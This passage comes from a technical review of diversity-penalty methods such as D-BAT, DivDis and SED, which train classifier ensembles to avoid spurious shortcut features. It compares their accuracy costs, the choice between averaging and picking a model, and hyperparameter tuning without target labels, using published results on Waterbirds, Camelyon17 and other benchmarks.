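One of the two reasons for such losses is that the penalty can interfere with learning a feature that the network would otherwise learn well. On the collages, a user for whom the digit was the right feature would lose about four points with 32 or more gradient-penalised models. D-BAT avoids this loss because it keeps its first, normally trained model. Adding one normally trained model to a gradient-penalised set would also avoid it, with little extra computation.

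The other reason is that the complex feature may be less reliable on familiar data. In Teney and colleagues' example of birds against blue skies, some shapes may be ambiguous, so a model that relies on shape makes more mistakes than one that relies on the sky. On the collages, switching from the digits to the CIFAR-10 block would lower accuracy by 31 points, even at the ceiling accuracy. This loss is worth accepting only if the user expects the digits to become unreliable.

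Accuracy can also rise. On the chest X-rays, DivDis raised overall accuracy from 88.3% to 93.4%. But the AUC rose only from 0.828 to 0.836, so most of the gain probably came from a better cut-off between the two labels rather than a better ranking of the patients.

### Averaging the models or picking one

After training, a user can average the models' predictions or keep a single model. Averaging needs no labels, but it can undo the benefit of the diversity penalty. Suppose c is the true feature and the input is (0,1), so c = 0 and s = 1. A model that predicts c gives the wrong label, 1, a probability of 10%, and a more confident model that predicts s gives it 99%. The average is 54.5%, so the pair gets the input wrong. With four models that predict s and one that predicts c, the average rises to 81%. If the same happens on (1,0), the ensemble scores 50% on balanced data, although the model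 that predicts c is right on every input.

The table compares the two approaches using results from Rubinstein et al., Pagliardini et al., and Teney et al. The Waterbirds figures are for the worst group.

| Test data | Method | Models | Best model | Averaged predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Ordinary training | 4 | 76.5 | 72.0 |
| Waterbirds | DivDis | 4 | 87.2 | 78.3 |
| Waterbirds | SED | 4 | 83.5 | 80.6 |
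| Camelyon17 | D-BAT, disagreement images from another hospital | 2 | 88.8 | 85.9 |
| PACS | Gradient penalty | 64 | 84.2 | 82.5 |
| Office-Home | D-BAT, disagreement images from art | 2 | 51.7 | 54.5 |
| ImageNet-A | SED | 50 | 39.0 | 50.6 |

Picking the best model worked better than averaging on Waterbirds, where one known shortcut misleads the models in the same way. On PACS, averaging 64 heads did slightly worse than using a random one, which scored 82.9% on average. Averaging worked better on Office-Home and ImageNet-A, which have many classes and no single known shortcut, so different models probably make different mistakes, which averaging can cancel. Picking has an advantage in this comparison because it uses labels to find the best model, and averaging doesn't need them.

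Averaging also means running every model on each new input. With DivDis this adds almost no computation or memory, but five D-BAT networks take about five times as much of both as one. To reduce this computation, Rubinstein and colleagues tried a "model soup", which averages the models' weights to produce a single network. With five SED models, the soup scored 40.3% on ImageNet-A, compared with 43.0% for averaged predictions. With fifty, it scored 39.2%, compared with 50.6%, so most of the benefit of the larger set disappeared.

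### Tuning without the right labels

When the features are completely correlated, researchers can't use accuracy on held-out training data to tell whether a diversity penalty is working, because two models that both predict s also score 100%. The table lists what each method needs and how the researchers provided it in their main experiments.

| Method | Unlabelled disagreement data | Main settings | Data used for tuning | Labels used to pick a model |
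|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty (2021) | None | Penalty strength, number of models | Labelled test images for BAR | Test labels |
| D-BAT | Yes | Penalty strength, number of models | Labelled validation images from outside the training distribution | The same validation labels |
| DivDis | Yes | Two penalty strengths, expected label mix, number of heads | Labelled target images; held-out training images in a separate check | Usually 16 target labels |
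| ACE | Yes | Assumed share of disagreements, balance between the patterns, loss weight | Held-out training data and unlabelled target data | Test labels |
| SED | None | Penalty strength, number of models | For detection, performance on the unfamiliar test images | None if averaging |

Whether a developer would have the validation data used for D-BAT depends on the task. For Camelyon17, Pagliardini and colleagues used labelled images from a second new hospital, which a developer might well have. For Office-Home, they used labelled photographs in the same style as the test images, but a developer who had those could simply train on them.

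The researchers tried six or seven penalty strengths per dataset and kept the one with the highest validation accuracy averaged over both models. This rule can reject the most useful pair. For example, a pair that scores 80% and 80% ranks above one that scores 93% and 65%, although only the second pair contains a model worth picking. The rule therefore favours weak penalties, which may be one reason the strength chosen for Camelyon17 was the lowest they tried.

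Tuning on unlabelled data does not work for every method. Daniels and colleagues chose ACE's settings by its loss on held-out training and unlabelled data, but when they did the same for D-BAT, the results on Waterbirds were extremely poor. They suspect that D-BAT can overfit to the disagreement loss. A model that only distinguishes the two datasets would overfit in this way and still score very well on the held-out loss. They instead chose D-BAT's settings by accuracy on held-out training data.

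By contrast, when Lee and colleagues varied DivDis's settings on Waterbirds, held-out training accuracy did indicate which values were good. They tried strengths from 1 to 1,000 for the independence term and from 0.1 to 100 for the label-mix term. They found the same pattern on CelebA.

Both training sets, however, contain exceptions to the spurious correlation, so held-out accuracy gives some information about the true feature. If the correlation were complete, held-out accuracy could still rule out penalties so strong that the heads no longer fit the labels, but not penalties too weak to make the heads rely on different features. No single penalty strength suits every task, either. On the completely correlated datasets, Lee and colleagues set the weight of the independence term to 10 for Waterbirds and CelebA and to 1,000 for MultiNLI.

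Their check also kept the network fixed, whereas later tests by Benoit and colleagues found gaps of 10 to 21 points between the best pretrained network and the second best. Trying ten networks with four values of each penalty strength takes 160 DivDis runs, or about as much computation as 320 ordinary runs. Using default strengths would reduce this to ten runs, but the user would still have to compare the networks on labelled target images. Lee and colleagues' formula gives about 1,340 randomly chosen target images to label to find the best of the 20 heads from those runs with 95% confidence, if that head leads the next by 10 points. The formula is cautious, but the search could still need far more labels than the 16 that were usually enough to choose between two heads. With that many labels, the user could reasonably retrain the last layer of an ordinary network instead, which Lee and colleagues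 compared with DivDis only up to 128 labels.
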